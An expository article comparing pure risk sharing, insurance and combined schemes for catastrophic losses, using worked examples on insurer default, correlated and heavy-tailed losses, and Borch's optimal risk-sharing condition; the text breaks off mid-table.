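# Pure risk sharing and insurance for catastrophic losses compared

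## Paying before a disaster and paying after it

In pure risk sharing, a group agrees in advance how to divide whatever losses its members suffer, and nobody pays anything until a loss has happened. The members may be households, firms, regions or states. After a flood or an earthquake, each member receives a bill based on the agreed rule and the damage. Informal versions are old and common. Dhaene, Kazzi and Valdez (2024), in *Axiomatic characterizations of some simple risk-sharing rules*, mention communities in rural Tanzania that share the costs of illness and small Indian villages that help one another when bad weather hits the crops. With insurance, the customer pays a fixed price, the premium, at the start of the year, and a company promises to pay for the losses that follow.

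Whether people pay before or after a disaster determines who bears the uncertainty about its cost. Roth (1998) notes in *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California* that insurers, unlike sellers of most products, learn what their product cost only after selling it. The buyer knows the price from the start. Pure risk sharing has no seller, so the members learn what they owe only after the disaster. Their bill is a *call* (some papers say contribution, tax or assessment).

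Paying after a disaster can take a long time. The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994, and in February the insurance industry estimated its insured losses at $2.5 billion. The later estimates in Roth's table rise almost every other month, reaching $12.5 billion in July 1995, because owners discover the full damage only when they make repairs. A pool dividing that loss among its members would have had to keep asking them for more money for a year and a half.

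### Why fire and car insurance work

A company can promise to pay for other people's losses if it has enough customers with similar, independent losses and prices cautiously (Dhaene, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025, *Compensation-based risk-sharing*). Two losses are independent when knowing whether one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other.

Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1 percent chance of a fire in any year. The company expects 100 fires a year, and in about 95 years out of 100 it will see between 80 and 120. If its premiums can pay for 130 fires, they fall short less than once in 500 years. With only 100 households, the company expects one fire a year, but three or more occur in about 8 years out of 100. Each household faces the same risk in both cases, but the average loss per household is more predictable when the company insures more of them.

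Real fires behave much like this. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Fire Estimate Summaries (2014-2023)* reports between 344,600 and 380,900 residential building fires in the United States in every year of that decade, always within about 6 percent of the ten-year average. Car insurance claims vary a little more, but an insurer can still absorb the swings. Claims on private cars in California came to 84 percent of premiums in the California Department of Insurance's *2023 California P&C Premium and Loss Summary* (2024) and to 66 percent in the department's summary for 2025.

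In the same Californian records, claims on policies that regulators list as "fire" were about 29 percent of premiums in 2024, according to the department's *2025 CA Property & Casualty Market Share*. In 2025, the year of the Los Angeles wildfires, they were 138 percent. Kitchen fires in different houses are independent, but a wildfire causes claims across a whole neighbourhood on the same day.

### Ten towns and an insurer

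An example with ten towns introduces most of the vocabulary, much of which comes from *Disaster Risk Financing through Taxation* (Niakh, Charpentier and colleagues, 2025). Each town has a one-in-ten chance every year of suffering 100 million euros of damage, so its expected annual loss is 10 million. The sum of the ten losses in a given year is the *total loss*, S, which averages 100 million.

An insurer charges each town a premium of 13, which is the expected loss plus a *loading* of 30 percent for expenses and profit. In symbols, the premium is (1 + θ) × E[X_i], where θ is the loading and E[X_i] is the expected value of town i's loss, X_i. Niakh and colleagues also allow a further charge for losses that vary a great deal. The ten premiums bring in 130, and the insurer's owners put in 270 of their own. The total of 400 is the insurer's *capital*, K, which is everything it can pay claims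 with.

If four or fewer towns suffer damage, the insurer pays every claim. If five or more do, S exceeds K and the insurer is in *default*, meaning it cannot pay valid claims in full. Suppose eight towns suffer damage, so S is 800. Under *pro rata payment*, which gives every claimant the same fraction of its claim, each of the eight receives 50 of the 100 it claimed. The unpaid 50 is the town's *residual loss*.

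In 1992 California ran a fund that paid the deductible on earthquake damage, the first part of the repair bill, which an ordinary policy leaves to the owner. The legislature repealed it after one year. Roth estimates that if the fund had still existed at the time of the Northridge earthquake, it would have held about $400 million against $1.2 billion of claims and paid 33 cents on the dollar.

If the ten towns' losses are independent, their insurer would default about once in 600 years. That comfortably meets the 99.5 percent chance of paying in full that Dhaene, Chaudhry and colleagues give as an example of an adequate standard.

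Now suppose that a single storm damages all ten towns with probability one in ten, and otherwise damages none. Each town's expected loss is still 10, and the total still averages 100, but with the same funds as before the insurer would default one year in ten. To meet the 99.5 percent standard, it would need capital of 1,000. At the old premium, its owners would have to supply 870 of that instead of 270, and their average profit of 30 a year (leaving expenses aside) would fall from 11 percent of the money they put at risk to under 3.5 percent. To restore the 11 percent, the insurer would have to charge each town 19 instead of 13, which would raise the loading from 30 to 90 percent.

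Few disasters destroy either everything or nothing, as this storm does. In a report on earthquake exposure up to 2010, the California Department of Insurance gives the example of an insurer covering 100,000 homes around San Francisco Bay that would cost $20 billion to replace. The department considers it highly unlikely that one event could destroy them all. Most would be partly damaged and many untouched. When losses are uneven like this, the members of a pool who lose less can take on part of the larger losses. If every member loses the same amount at the same time, dividing the total equally leaves each with the loss they started with.

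By 2001, insurers had paid $15.3 billion in claims from the 1994 Northridge earthquake (Insurance Journal 2001), nearly four times the $3.95 billion in premiums that all California earthquake insurers had collected from 1969 through 1994. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, because few buildings had earthquake cover in the earlier years and insurers collected little premium. Roth argues that losses should instead be compared with current premium volume, which was about $1.5 billion in 1996 after steep rate increases. Another loss of $12.5 billion would then have used up more than eight years of premiums, within the five to ten years that many insurers regarded as a reasonable risk to take on a large earthquake. But insurers can cover a loss from earthquake premiums only if they have collected enough beforehand. In 1994 they had not, so they used money from their other lines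 of business and from other states.

### Correlated losses and heavy-tailed losses

Losses are *correlated* when they tend to arrive together. According to the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), one ice storm in Canada produced more than 840,000 insurance claims and cost insurers about 1.44 billion Canadian dollars. The average claim was modest, at roughly 1,700 dollars, but the total was large because so many claims came at once.

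A single *heavy-tailed* loss can be ruinous. The probability that it exceeds some amount x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. It is usually modelled with a power law, in which that probability is roughly proportional to x^(−α) when x is large. The number α is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Suppose a loss exceeds 10 in one year out of a hundred. If α is 2, it exceeds 100 in one year out of ten thousand. If the tail were exponential instead, it would exceed 100 in one year out of a hundred billion billion. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang, 2025) cites evidence of power-law tails for earthquakes, hurricanes, wildfires and river floods.

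When losses are heavy-tailed, their historical average is an unreliable guide to future losses. *Are Catastrophes Insurable*, published in Resources, reports that claims on the US federal flood insurance programme averaged $553 million a year before 2004. Including 2004 and 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, raises the average to $1.18 billion. Premiums based on the first average would be less than half those based on the second. If the tail exponent is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites published estimates of the exponent between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses, around 0.7 for some wind catastrophes and around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

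### How heavily a cost weighs

Average cost is not enough to rank these arrangements. A town that pays 10 every year has the same average cost as one that pays 100 every tenth year, but most people would rather live in the first. Economists represent this preference with a *disutility* function v(x), which measures how bad it is to bear a cost x. For anyone averse to risk, v rises faster as x grows.

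Niakh and colleagues use the convenient disutility function v(x) = e^x in their simulations. Under this function, a certain cost of 1 has disutility e, or 2.72. An even chance of paying 0 or 2 has an *expected disutility*, the probability-weighted average over its outcomes, of (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19. A member with this function therefore prefers the certain cost, although both options cost 1 on average. The member would pay up to 1.43 to avoid the gamble, since e^1.43 is about 4.19, and so would accept a loading of up to 43 percent.

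The maximum loading a member will accept falls as the possible losses get smaller. If the gamble is between 0 and 0.2, the same member will pay at most about 0.105 to avoid it, which is 5 percent above the expected loss. An insurer that adds 30 percent should find no customers. Any ranking by expected disutility therefore depends on how large the losses are relative to what the members can bear.

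Disutility also helps to judge a pool's rule for dividing losses. If two neighbours with equal risks have a joint loss of 2 to pay, tossing a coin and letting the loser pay everything gives each an expected disutility of 4.19, while splitting the bill evenly gives each 2.72. Both prefer the split, so the coin toss is not *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no change to the rule can help one member without harming another. The even split is Pareto-optimal, and so is a rule under which the first neighbour always pays the whole bill, because any relief for the first would come at the second's expense.

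A Pareto-optimal rule, then, is not necessarily fair, so actuaries test for fairness separately. A rule is *actuarially fair* if each member's expected payment equals the expected loss that member brings to the pool. The coin toss is actuarially fair, the rule that always bills the first neighbour is not, and the even split is both fair and Pareto-optimal. When members differ in wealth, exposure and caution, finding a rule that is both takes some mathematics. An insurance premium with a loading is never actuarially fair, because it exceeds the expected loss. The ten towns, for example, pay 13 for an expected loss of 10.

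### Four arrangements

Niakh and colleagues compare four ways of handling disaster losses. With *no cover*, each member bears its own damage. With *insurance*, members pay premiums and bear any losses left unpaid if the insurer defaults. With *pure sharing*, members pay only calls. A *combined scheme* uses insurance up to the insurer's capital, then calls on all members for the remaining losses. For the ten towns, with capital of 400 and calls split equally, the final cost to each town is as follows.

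| Arrangement | One town damaged: that town | One town damaged: each other town | Eight damaged: each of the eight | Eight damaged: each other town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Insurance | 13 | 13 | 63 | 13 |
| Pure sharing | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Combined scheme | 13 | 13 | 53 | 53 |

In the mild year, pure sharing is the cheapest protection because nobody pays a loading. In the bad year, it costs the towns 800 in total, compared with 530 under insurance, because the insurer's owners bear the other 270 and a pool has no owners to do so. The combined scheme also costs the towns 530 but spreads it evenly among them.

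The 80 in the third row also depends on all ten towns paying. Calls are set to add up to the total loss, which is why Dhaene, Chaudhry and colleagues describe this kind of sharing as free of insolvency risk. Dhaene, Kazzi and Valdez add the necessary condition that every member is willing to pay when the time comes. Advance deposits make refusal less likely, but rule it out only if each deposit is as large as the largest possible call. For the ten towns that is 100 each, and a town with 100 in reserve could have repaired its own damage without sharing the risk.

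The comparison depends on how often promised money fails to arrive, whether from an insurer or from fellow members, and how heavily the resulting costs weigh on those who bear them. Improving one can worsen the other. When a single storm hits either all ten towns or none, an insurer with capital of 1,000 never defaults, but it charges each town 19 a year. A town with disutility e^x, where x is its costs in hundreds, would pay no more than about 16.

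## What policyholders lose when an insurer cannot pay

Whether an insurer pays in full depends on the premiums it has collected, the money its owners have added and the total loss that year. The ten towns' insurer charged 13 for an expected loss of 10, with nothing extra for how much the losses vary. The full premium formula that Niakh and colleagues use includes that charge:

π_i = (1 + θ) × E[X_i] + η × σ[X_i]

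π_i is member i's premium and θ is the loading. The standard deviation σ[X_i] measures how far the loss typically lies from its average, and η is how much the insurer charges for each unit of it. A town with a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 has a standard deviation of 30. With θ at 0.3, its premium is 13 if η is zero and 16 if η is 0.1.

The premiums add up to k and the owners supply k₀, so the insurer's capital is K = k + k₀. For the ten towns (with η = 0), that is 130 + 270 = 400. The payment to a member with loss X_i depends on the size of the total loss S.

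| Total loss | Payment to member i | Chance if the towns' losses are independent | Chance if one storm hits all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below k: the insurer has a surplus | X_i, plus any agreed share of the surplus k − S | 74% | 90% |
| Between k and K: the owners' money fills the gap | X_i | 26% | 0% |
| Above K: default | K × X_i / S | 0.16% | 10% |

The premium is the same in both columns because the formula prices each town separately, and correlation affects only the total, S. A town's standard deviation is 30 whether or not its neighbours suffer damage on the same day, so the insurer does not charge more for correlated losses, even when η is high.

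Default also raises the owners' average profit. In the single-storm case, they keep 130 in nine years out of ten and lose their 270 in the tenth, for an average profit of 90 a year. An insurer that always paid in full would average 30. The other 60 comes from the towns, which have 600 in claims go unpaid one year in ten. The towns pay 130 a year in premiums and receive an average of 40 a year in claim payments.

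### More correlation at the same price

Charpentier and Le Maux (2014), in *Natural Catastrophe Insurance*, model insurer default in a region of n inhabitants, each of whom faces the same possible loss, l, with the same probability, p. Everyone pays the same premium, π, and the insurer's owners supply capital of c per policy. If X is the share of inhabitants who suffer a loss, the insurer defaults when X exceeds (π + c)/l. The chance of default therefore depends on the premium, the capital and how losses cluster, whereas earlier models often took it as given.

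In the simulations, a natural catastrophe occurs with a fixed probability each year and makes a loss more likely for everyone, by an amount that depends on a coefficient δ. A catastrophe has no effect when δ is 0, doubles each inhabitant's chance of a loss when δ is 0.5, and multiplies it by ten when δ is 0.9. The chance of a loss in ordinary years falls as δ rises, so each inhabitant's overall probability of a loss stays the same.

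The table below applies the model to 1,000 inhabitants who each have a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 in any year. A catastrophe happens one year in twenty. The premium is 200 and the owners supply 50 per policy, so the insurer can pay if no more than a quarter of its customers claim.

| δ | Share claiming in an ordinary year | Share claiming in a catastrophe year | Chance of default per year | Share of all claims made in default years | Fraction paid in default |
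|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | near 0 | near 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 19% | near 0 | near 0 | – |
| 0.8 | 8.3% | 42% | 5% | 21% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 6.9% | 69% | 5% | 34% | 36% |

Between 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of default jumps from almost nothing to 5 percent, although the premium and capital stay the same. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the chance of default remains 5 percent, but victims of a catastrophe receive much less.

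The annual chance of default also understates the risk to someone with a claim. At a δ of 0.9, the insurer fails in one year out of twenty, but about a third of all claims arise in those years. In the towns' single-storm case, the insurer fails in one year out of ten, and all claims arise in those years.

Shareholders have little reason of their own to prevent this. Charpentier and Le Maux show that, at a given premium, more capital lowers the insurer's expected profit, because shareholders have more to lose in a default. Limited liability can even make a very low premium profitable. With δ at 0.9 and 50 of shareholders' capital per policy, the insurer would break even at a premium of about 72, although each customer's expected loss is 100. It would collect enough to pay claims in ordinary years but leave most of the losses in a catastrophe unpaid. Customers who care about being paid can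 give shareholders a reason to hold more capital, and Charpentier and Le Maux cite several American studies in which demand responded to insurers' financial-strength ratings.

### Five policies and a shortfall of 500

When an insurer defaults, the victims bear the whole shortfall, but the policyholders could agree to share it among all of them. Charpentier and le Maux (2011), in *Insurance of Natural Catastrophes*, compare these outcomes using an example of five policies. Each policyholder pays a premium of 100 and has a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000. Together with the owners' 1,000, the premiums allow the insurer to pay up to 1,500. Two policyholders then suffer losses and claim 2,000 in total.

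Under pro rata payment, each victim receives 750 of the 1,000 claimed. The unpaid 250 and the premium of 100 leave each victim at −350, while the other three members are at −100. If all five cover the shortfall instead, each pays a call of 100, the victims receive their full 1,000, and everyone ends at −200.

| | Each of the two victims | Each of the other three | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
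| Insurer defaults, no calls | −350 | −100 | −1,000 |
| All five cover the shortfall | −200 | −200 | −1,000 |

The calls bring in no outside money. In both cases, the owners lose their 1,000 and the policyholders together bear the other 1,000. With the calls, three people pay 100 more so that two can pay 150 less.

Before the losses happen, nobody knows who the victims will be. If there are going to be two, each policyholder has a 40 percent chance of ending at −350 and a 60 percent chance of ending at −100, an average of −200. Under the disutility function e^x, where x is the loss in hundreds, that gamble is as bad as losing 270 for certain. The policyholders would therefore all agree in advance to pay 200 each.

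If all five suffered losses, the calls would achieve nothing, because each policyholder would pay a call of 700 to recover an unpaid 700.

### Why a guarantee is worth paying for

Charpentier and Le Maux's one-region model extends this comparison to any number of people. With *limited liability*, the insurer pays what it has and the victims bear the rest. An *unlimited guarantee* is the combined scheme with the government billing every policyholder the same amount to cover the shortfall.

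Suppose a share x of the inhabitants suffer losses, and x is large enough to bankrupt the insurer. The insurer has π + c per policy, so each victim receives (π + c)/x. A policyholder under limited liability then faces a gamble:

- with probability x, a cost of π + l − (π + c)/x;
- with probability 1 − x, a cost of π.

The average of the two is xl − c. Under the guarantee, each policyholder pays with certainty π plus a call of xl − π − c, which also totals xl − c.

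Limited-liability insurance is therefore a *mean-preserving spread* of insurance with the guarantee, which means that the average cost is the same but the possible costs are further apart. (The paper's introduction reverses this relation, but its derivation is correct.) Anyone averse to risk prefers the less scattered costs. This holds for every x that causes default, except when everyone suffers a loss. For smaller x, the two arrangements cost the same, so the guarantee must give lower expected disutility when averaged over all possible years.

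Risk-averse buyers will therefore pay more for a policy with the guarantee. In Charpentier and Le Maux's main simulation, δ is 0.9, the owners supply 50 per policy for a loss of 1,000, and the policyholders' preferences correspond to a disutility of e^(2x), with x in thousands. The policyholders would pay up to 206 for insurance with limited liability and up to 216 for insurance with the guarantee.

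The same people would pay about 247 for insurance from a company that could never default. The risk of default lowers the policy's value by 41, and the guarantee restores only 10 of that. In a catastrophe year, 69 percent of the inhabitants are victims, so most of the people paying calls are paying for their own repairs. When δ is 0.8, fewer people suffer losses at once and the shortfall is smaller. Buyers would then pay about 240 with or without the guarantee.

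Who benefits from the guarantee depends on competition. A monopolist can take all the extra value by raising its premium to the most that buyers will pay. With competition or a regulated price, policyholders keep that value.

The proof compares the two arrangements at the same premium and capital. In practice a guarantee could change both. For example, customers might stop checking whether their insurer was sound, and the insurer might then hold less capital. Charpentier and Le Maux also assume that building and land-use rules prevent the guarantee from encouraging people to live in dangerous places.

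The model's policyholders are identical and equally likely to need help, so an equal call on each of them is fair. A household on a hill might be better off without the guarantee if it must share the shortfall of households on a flood plain. Charpentier and Le Maux examine this conflict in a second model with two regions.

The model also assumes everyone pays the call. In the five-policy example, if the three undamaged policyholders refused, the two victims would be back at −350. Charpentier and Le Maux note that policyholders could leave the programme to avoid a call, which is why governments usually collect such money from taxpayers.

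### How buyers respond to the risk of default

A member without a guarantee can still choose how much cover to buy. In standard insurance theory, a risk-averse person offered an actuarially fair price buys full cover, a result known as Mossin's theorem. In 1990 Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger showed that the theorem fails when the insurer may not pay. Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, set out Doherty and Schlesinger's model, in which the buyer has no loss, a loss that the insurer pays, or a loss that the insurer does not pay. The last outcome is the worst, and it is worse than having no insurance because the buyer has also lost the premium.

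Suppose the buyer starts with full cover at a fair price that accounts for the risk of non-payment. Giving up a little cover saves some premium in every outcome, and the saving is worth most when a claim goes unpaid. The lost cover matters only when the insurer pays, and a buyer who still receives almost full payment can easily bear the difference. The buyer therefore prefers slightly less than full cover.

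The risk that an insurer will default can have little effect on how much insurance a town should buy. If the insurer of one of the ten towns, with disutility e^x and x in hundreds, fails to pay one valid claim in ten, the town would still insure about 98 percent of its possible loss at a fair price. This assumes that the town recovers nothing on an unpaid claim. Doherty and Schlesinger found that if the insurer pays most of the claim even in default, full cover or more can be the best choice, because extra cover also raises the payment in default.

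*Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance* (Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1987) showed that more cautious people do not necessarily buy more insurance from an unreliable insurer. For example, someone who cares only about the worst possible outcome will buy no cover, because with insurance they could bear the full loss and also have paid the premium.

Peter and Ying add that customers rarely know the probability that an insurer will fail to pay. They show that people who dislike both risk and unknown probabilities buy less cover than they would if they knew the probability.

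People asked directly reacted much more strongly than these models predict. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house that would cost $125,000 to replace, with a 1 in 200 chance of a fire each year. The median student would pay at most $700 for ordinary fire insurance. The students then considered a policy with a 1 percent chance that the company would not pay after a fire. The company would draw a two-digit number and refuse the claim if it matched the last two digits of the owner's social security number. For this policy, the median student would pay at most $500.

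| Respondents | Type of insurance | Ordinary policy | Policy with 1% non-payment | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | Fire, $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | Fire, $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

In the car and investment surveys, the researchers told respondents the price of the ordinary policy and asked only how much less they would pay for the risky one.

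Expected utility theory, the framework behind the models above, predicts a discount of about 1 percent. With a common (logarithmic) utility function, someone willing to pay $700 for the ordinary policy should pay about $693 for the risky one. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty utility functions, some extremely risk-averse, and the largest discount was 1.4 percent. They explain the gap with prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities. Using published estimates of that weighting, they calculate a discount of about 23 percent for the 1 in 200 fire risk.

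The questions were hypothetical, and they drew respondents' attention to the risk of non-payment in a way that real insurance contracts do not. Wakker and colleagues point out that almost every policy carries some risk of this kind but that sellers seldom mention it. The surveys therefore show how people react when they know about the risk, and many customers of a weak insurer may be unaware of it.

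Wakker and colleagues asked 57 business students in Chicago about two insurance policies, one certain to pay 99 percent of any claim and the other with a 99 percent chance of paying in full and otherwise paying nothing. The median student would pay 95 percent of the ordinary price for the first policy, but only half the ordinary price for the second. An insurer's default with pro rata payment falls between these cases, because customers face a small chance of default but still receive part of their claim if it happens. If customers react to this risk even partly as the students did to the second policy, they would pay more for a guarantee than the 10 it adds in Charpentier and Le Maux's simulation.

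### Paying policyholders for the risk they bear

An insurer can also compensate its customers for the risk of default by returning part of its surplus in good years. Coculescu and Delbaen work out how much it should return in *Fairness Principles for Insurance Contracts in the Presence of Default Risk* (2020; published in *Mathematical Finance* in 2022). They call a set of contracts fair if no group of policyholders would do better by leaving and insuring separately, after counting the cost of covering their residual losses elsewhere. The insurer sets its premiums from the total loss, so correlation between losses affects the price. It uses probabilities adjusted to give bad outcomes extra weight, which adds a loading to the premiums.

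Their formula for the share of the surplus that goes to policyholder i is:

share_i = E\*[(X_i / S) × (S − K)⁺] / E\*[(S − k)⁺]

E\* is an average under the adjusted probabilities, and the superscript plus means negative amounts count as zero. In default, S − K is the total shortfall and X_i/S is the policyholder's part of it, so the numerator is the value of that policyholder's residual loss. The denominator is the value of all losses that the premiums do not cover, whether they fall on the owners or the policyholders. Each party's share of the surplus therefore equals its share of the losses beyond the premiums.

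In the single-storm case, premiums cover 130 of the total loss of 1,000. The owners bear 270 of the remaining 870 and the towns bear 600, so the towns should together receive 69 percent of the surplus. In a year without a storm, each town gets back about 9 of its premium of 13. The owners' average profit falls from 90 to about 9, or just under 3.5 percent of the 270 they put at risk, which is the same rate of return they would earn by supplying 870 and always paying in full.

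The insurance is worth having for the towns only if it comes with the refund. With disutility e^x, going without cover is as bad for a town as a guaranteed cost of about 16 a year. Insurance from this company without a refund is as bad as a guaranteed cost of 21, since the town pays 13 every year and still loses 60 in the storm. With the refund, the equivalent cost is between 13 and 14.

The refund does not help a town in the year of the storm, when it still receives only 40 of the 100 it claimed. Coculescu and Delbaen leave out payments between policyholders after a disaster because ordinary insurance customers do not compensate one another, while Niakh and colleagues include them as calls. Coculescu and Delbaen also find that everyone's residual risk would be greater if shareholders ranked equally with claimants in a default instead of being paid only after all claims. More than one way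 of dividing the surplus can satisfy their definition of a fair contract.

### Solvency rules and actual insolvencies

Regulators try to make default rare by requiring insurers to hold a minimum amount of capital. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough to stay solvent over the next year with a probability of 99.5 percent, which allows one failure in 200 years. In the one-region example with δ at 0.9, the insurer would need about 710 per policy to meet this standard. At a premium of 200, its owners would have to supply about 510 of that instead of 50.

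A limit on the probability of default does not limit how much goes unpaid when an insurer defaults. Switzerland's solvency test partly accounts for this by using the average result in the worst 1 percent of years. A claimant's risk of meeting a default can also be higher than the insurer's 0.5 percent annual probability of default. If customers have a 10 percent chance of a loss each year, and all of them suffer one in the year of default, then 5 percent of all claims fall in such years.

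In the United States, 36 insurers became insolvent between 1969 and 1998 primarily because of catastrophe losses, according to figures that Charpentier and Le Maux cite. Twenty of them failed from 1989 to 1993, or four a year, compared with fewer than one a year in the rest of the period. Insurers with customers in the path of the same hurricane tend to fail together, much as their customers tend to make claims together.

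Niakh and colleagues attribute all 20 failures to Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Charpentier and Le Maux say only that the failures happened in the same period as Hugo, which is more plausible. They also report that 11 small insurers in Florida filed for bankruptcy in 1992, the year of Hurricane Andrew, because they did not have enough reserves or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves). Another 27 insurers became insolvent between 2004 and 2011, after the hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004 and 2005. About a dozen companies that sold homeowners' insurance in Louisiana failed after the hurricanes of 2020 and 2021.

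These counts do not measure how much policyholders lost. After Andrew, Florida's guaranty fund took over the claims of the failed companies. Such funds are a kind of pool, because they collect money from the surviving insurers after a default. They usually cap what they pay on each claim, and Peter and Ying note that customers of a failed insurer may still not know how much they will receive or when.

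The counts also leave out people whose insurer stopped covering them before a disaster. Niakh and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2024 that American insurers had stopped renewing policies on properties at high risk from wildfires or hurricanes. A company that withdraws from a dangerous area reduces its chance of default, but its former customers may then have no cover.

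## How a pool divides a total loss

A pool has no capital to run out, but its members must agree in advance how much each will pay for every possible total loss. The ten towns could divide each loss equally because they were identical. Suppose instead that two unequal regions share their losses. Region 1 owns 4.5 billion euros of property and loses 1.8 billion in an average year. Region 2 owns 10 billion and loses 4 billion. With an equal split, region 1 would pay 2.9 billion a year on average, and after a storm that destroyed all the property in both regions, it would owe 7.25 billion, more than its own property was worth.

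Dividing losses in proportion to each region's expected loss would be fairer, but it ignores how well each region can bear a large bill. The economist Karl Borch studied this problem in *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* (1960), using two insurance companies negotiating to take over parts of each other's risks. Neither has to sign, so a treaty must leave both better off. The mathematics that grew out of this work applies equally to towns and regions.

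### Borch's condition

Let T_i(s) be member i's call when the total loss is s. Each member has a disutility function v_i and a positive weight a_i. The members look for the calls that minimise the weighted sum of their expected disutilities,

a_1 E[v_1(T_1(S))] + … + a_n E[v_n(T_n(S))],

on the condition that the calls add up to s for every possible s.

Any rule that solves this problem is Pareto-optimal. If another rule could help one member without harming the rest, it would make the weighted sum smaller, but the sum is already as small as possible. Gerber (1978), in *Pareto-Optimal Risk Exchanges and Related Decision Problems*, adds that under a condition most applications satisfy, the members can obtain every Pareto-optimal rule by varying the weights.

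The expected disutilities are averages over all possible totals, and the way the members divide one total does not restrict how they divide another. They can therefore solve the problem separately for each s. Write v_i' for marginal disutility, the extra disutility of paying one more euro. Suppose that at some total, a_1 v_1' is 3 and a_2 v_2' is 2. Moving a euro from region 1's call to region 2's then lowers the weighted sum by about 1. Such moves help until the two numbers are equal, so the best division satisfies

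a_i v_i'(T_i(s)) = Λ(s) for every member i.

This is Borch's condition. Λ(s) is the same for all members and rises with s. It is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that calls add up to the total loss, and it measures how much the weighted sum would grow if the loss were one euro larger.

The exponential disutility v_i(x) = γ_i e^(x/γ_i) has marginal disutility e^(x/γ_i), so the condition gives T_i = γ_i ln(Λ/a_i). A member with a larger weight a_i pays a smaller call T_i.

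Borch's condition contains no probabilities, so once the members have chosen their weights, the efficient division of a loss of 8 billion is the same whether such a loss comes every ten years or every thousand. This holds only if the members agree on the probabilities, which is the first assumption in *Optimal Risk Exchanges* (Buhlmann and Jewell, 1979). If member i assigns probability p_i(ω) to disaster ω, the condition becomes a_i p_i(ω) v_i'(T_i) = Λ(ω). A region that considered floods less likely than its partner did would then take on more than its usual share of flood losses, in return for paying less after other disasters.

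### Why only the total matters

Suppose the two regions together lose 8 billion in each of two years. In the first year, region 1 has 3 billion of the damage and region 2 has 5 billion. In the second, region 2 has all of it. The problem of dividing the loss is the same in both years because the total, weights and disutility functions are the same. For risk-averse members this problem has only one solution, so region 1 pays the same call in both years.

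Mahul (2003), in *Efficient Risk Sharing within a Catastrophe Insurance Pool*, calls this the mutuality principle and credits it to Borch. Borch called it "non olet" ("it does not stink"), the emperor Vespasian's supposed defence of money raised by taxing urine. Similarly, once a loss enters the pool, it does not matter where it came from.

A rule that broke the principle would add unnecessary risk. Suppose that in years when the total loss is 8 billion, region 1 pays 2 billion half of the time and 3 billion the other half, depending on where the damage fell. Region 2 then pays 6 or 5 billion. If region 1 always paid 2.5 billion in those years and region 2 always paid 5.5 billion, their average costs would stay the same and both would face less uncertainty.

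The principle also means that a member's own damage affects its bill only by raising the total. If one of the ten towns builds a flood wall and avoids 100 million euros of damage, its call falls by only 10 million. Mahul therefore assumes away moral hazard, where members take less care because others share the cost, and adverse selection, where those most eager to join know they are riskier than they appear. To discourage carelessness, a pool could make each member keep part of its own loss, as an insurance deductible does, but this would divide risk less efficiently.

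### Who pays the next euro

Borch's condition also determines how the members divide an increase in the total loss. Differentiating it with respect to s gives

a_i v_i''(T_i) × T_i'(s) = Λ'(s).

Here T_i'(s) is member i's share of the next euro of loss. Dividing this equation by Borch's condition removes the weight:

T_i'(s) = γ_i × Λ'(s)/Λ(s), where γ_i = v_i'(T_i)/v_i''(T_i).

The quantity γ_i is member i's *risk tolerance*. Of two members facing the same small risk, one with twice the tolerance would pay about half as much to be rid of it. Since the shares of the next euro must add up to one,

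T_i'(s) = γ_i / (γ_1 + … + γ_n).

Members therefore split each extra euro of loss in proportion to their risk tolerance, a result that Robert Wilson published in 1968. With exponential disutility, each member's tolerance is constant. If region 1's tolerance is €1 billion and region 2's is €2 billion, region 1 pays a third of each extra euro and region 2 pays two thirds, regardless of which region suffers more damage.

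The weights no longer appear in this formula, but they still determine the starting value from which each member's call rises. Wyler (1990) proves in *Pareto Optimal Risk Exchanges and a System of Differential Equations* that these equations have exactly one solution for each set of starting values that adds up correctly. Together, the equations and starting values describe every efficient rule that puts no limits on the calls.

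According to *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), Wilson was mainly interested in whether a group that shares risk efficiently can act as a single decision-maker. It can if its members have exponential disutility and shared beliefs, and its risk tolerance is then the sum of theirs. The ten towns, each with a tolerance of 100 million, would judge a risk to the whole pool as one town with a tolerance of a billion would. The question is harder when members disagree about probabilities. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result by showing that linear sharing of losses is sufficient for a group to act as a single decision-maker but not always necessary.

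For many disutility functions, risk tolerance changes with the size of the call, and members' shares change with the total loss. Niakh (2023), in *A fixed point approach for computing actuarially fair Pareto optimal risk-sharing rules*, gives an example with four members who bring identical risks and differ only in caution. Under the fair and efficient rule, the more cautious members pay more of a small total and the less cautious pay more of a large one. All four have the same expected call, so members who pay more in the worst years must pay less in the mild ones.

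### No call below zero or above a member's wealth

Nothing so far prevents a call from being negative. Buhlmann and Jewell show the consequences in an example with five insurance companies whose expected losses add up to 1.

| Company | Risk tolerance | Expected loss | Share of each extra unit of loss | Fixed payment every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6% | pays 0.094 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 2.9% | pays 0.171 |
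| 3 | 15 | 0.2 | 8.8% | pays 0.112 |
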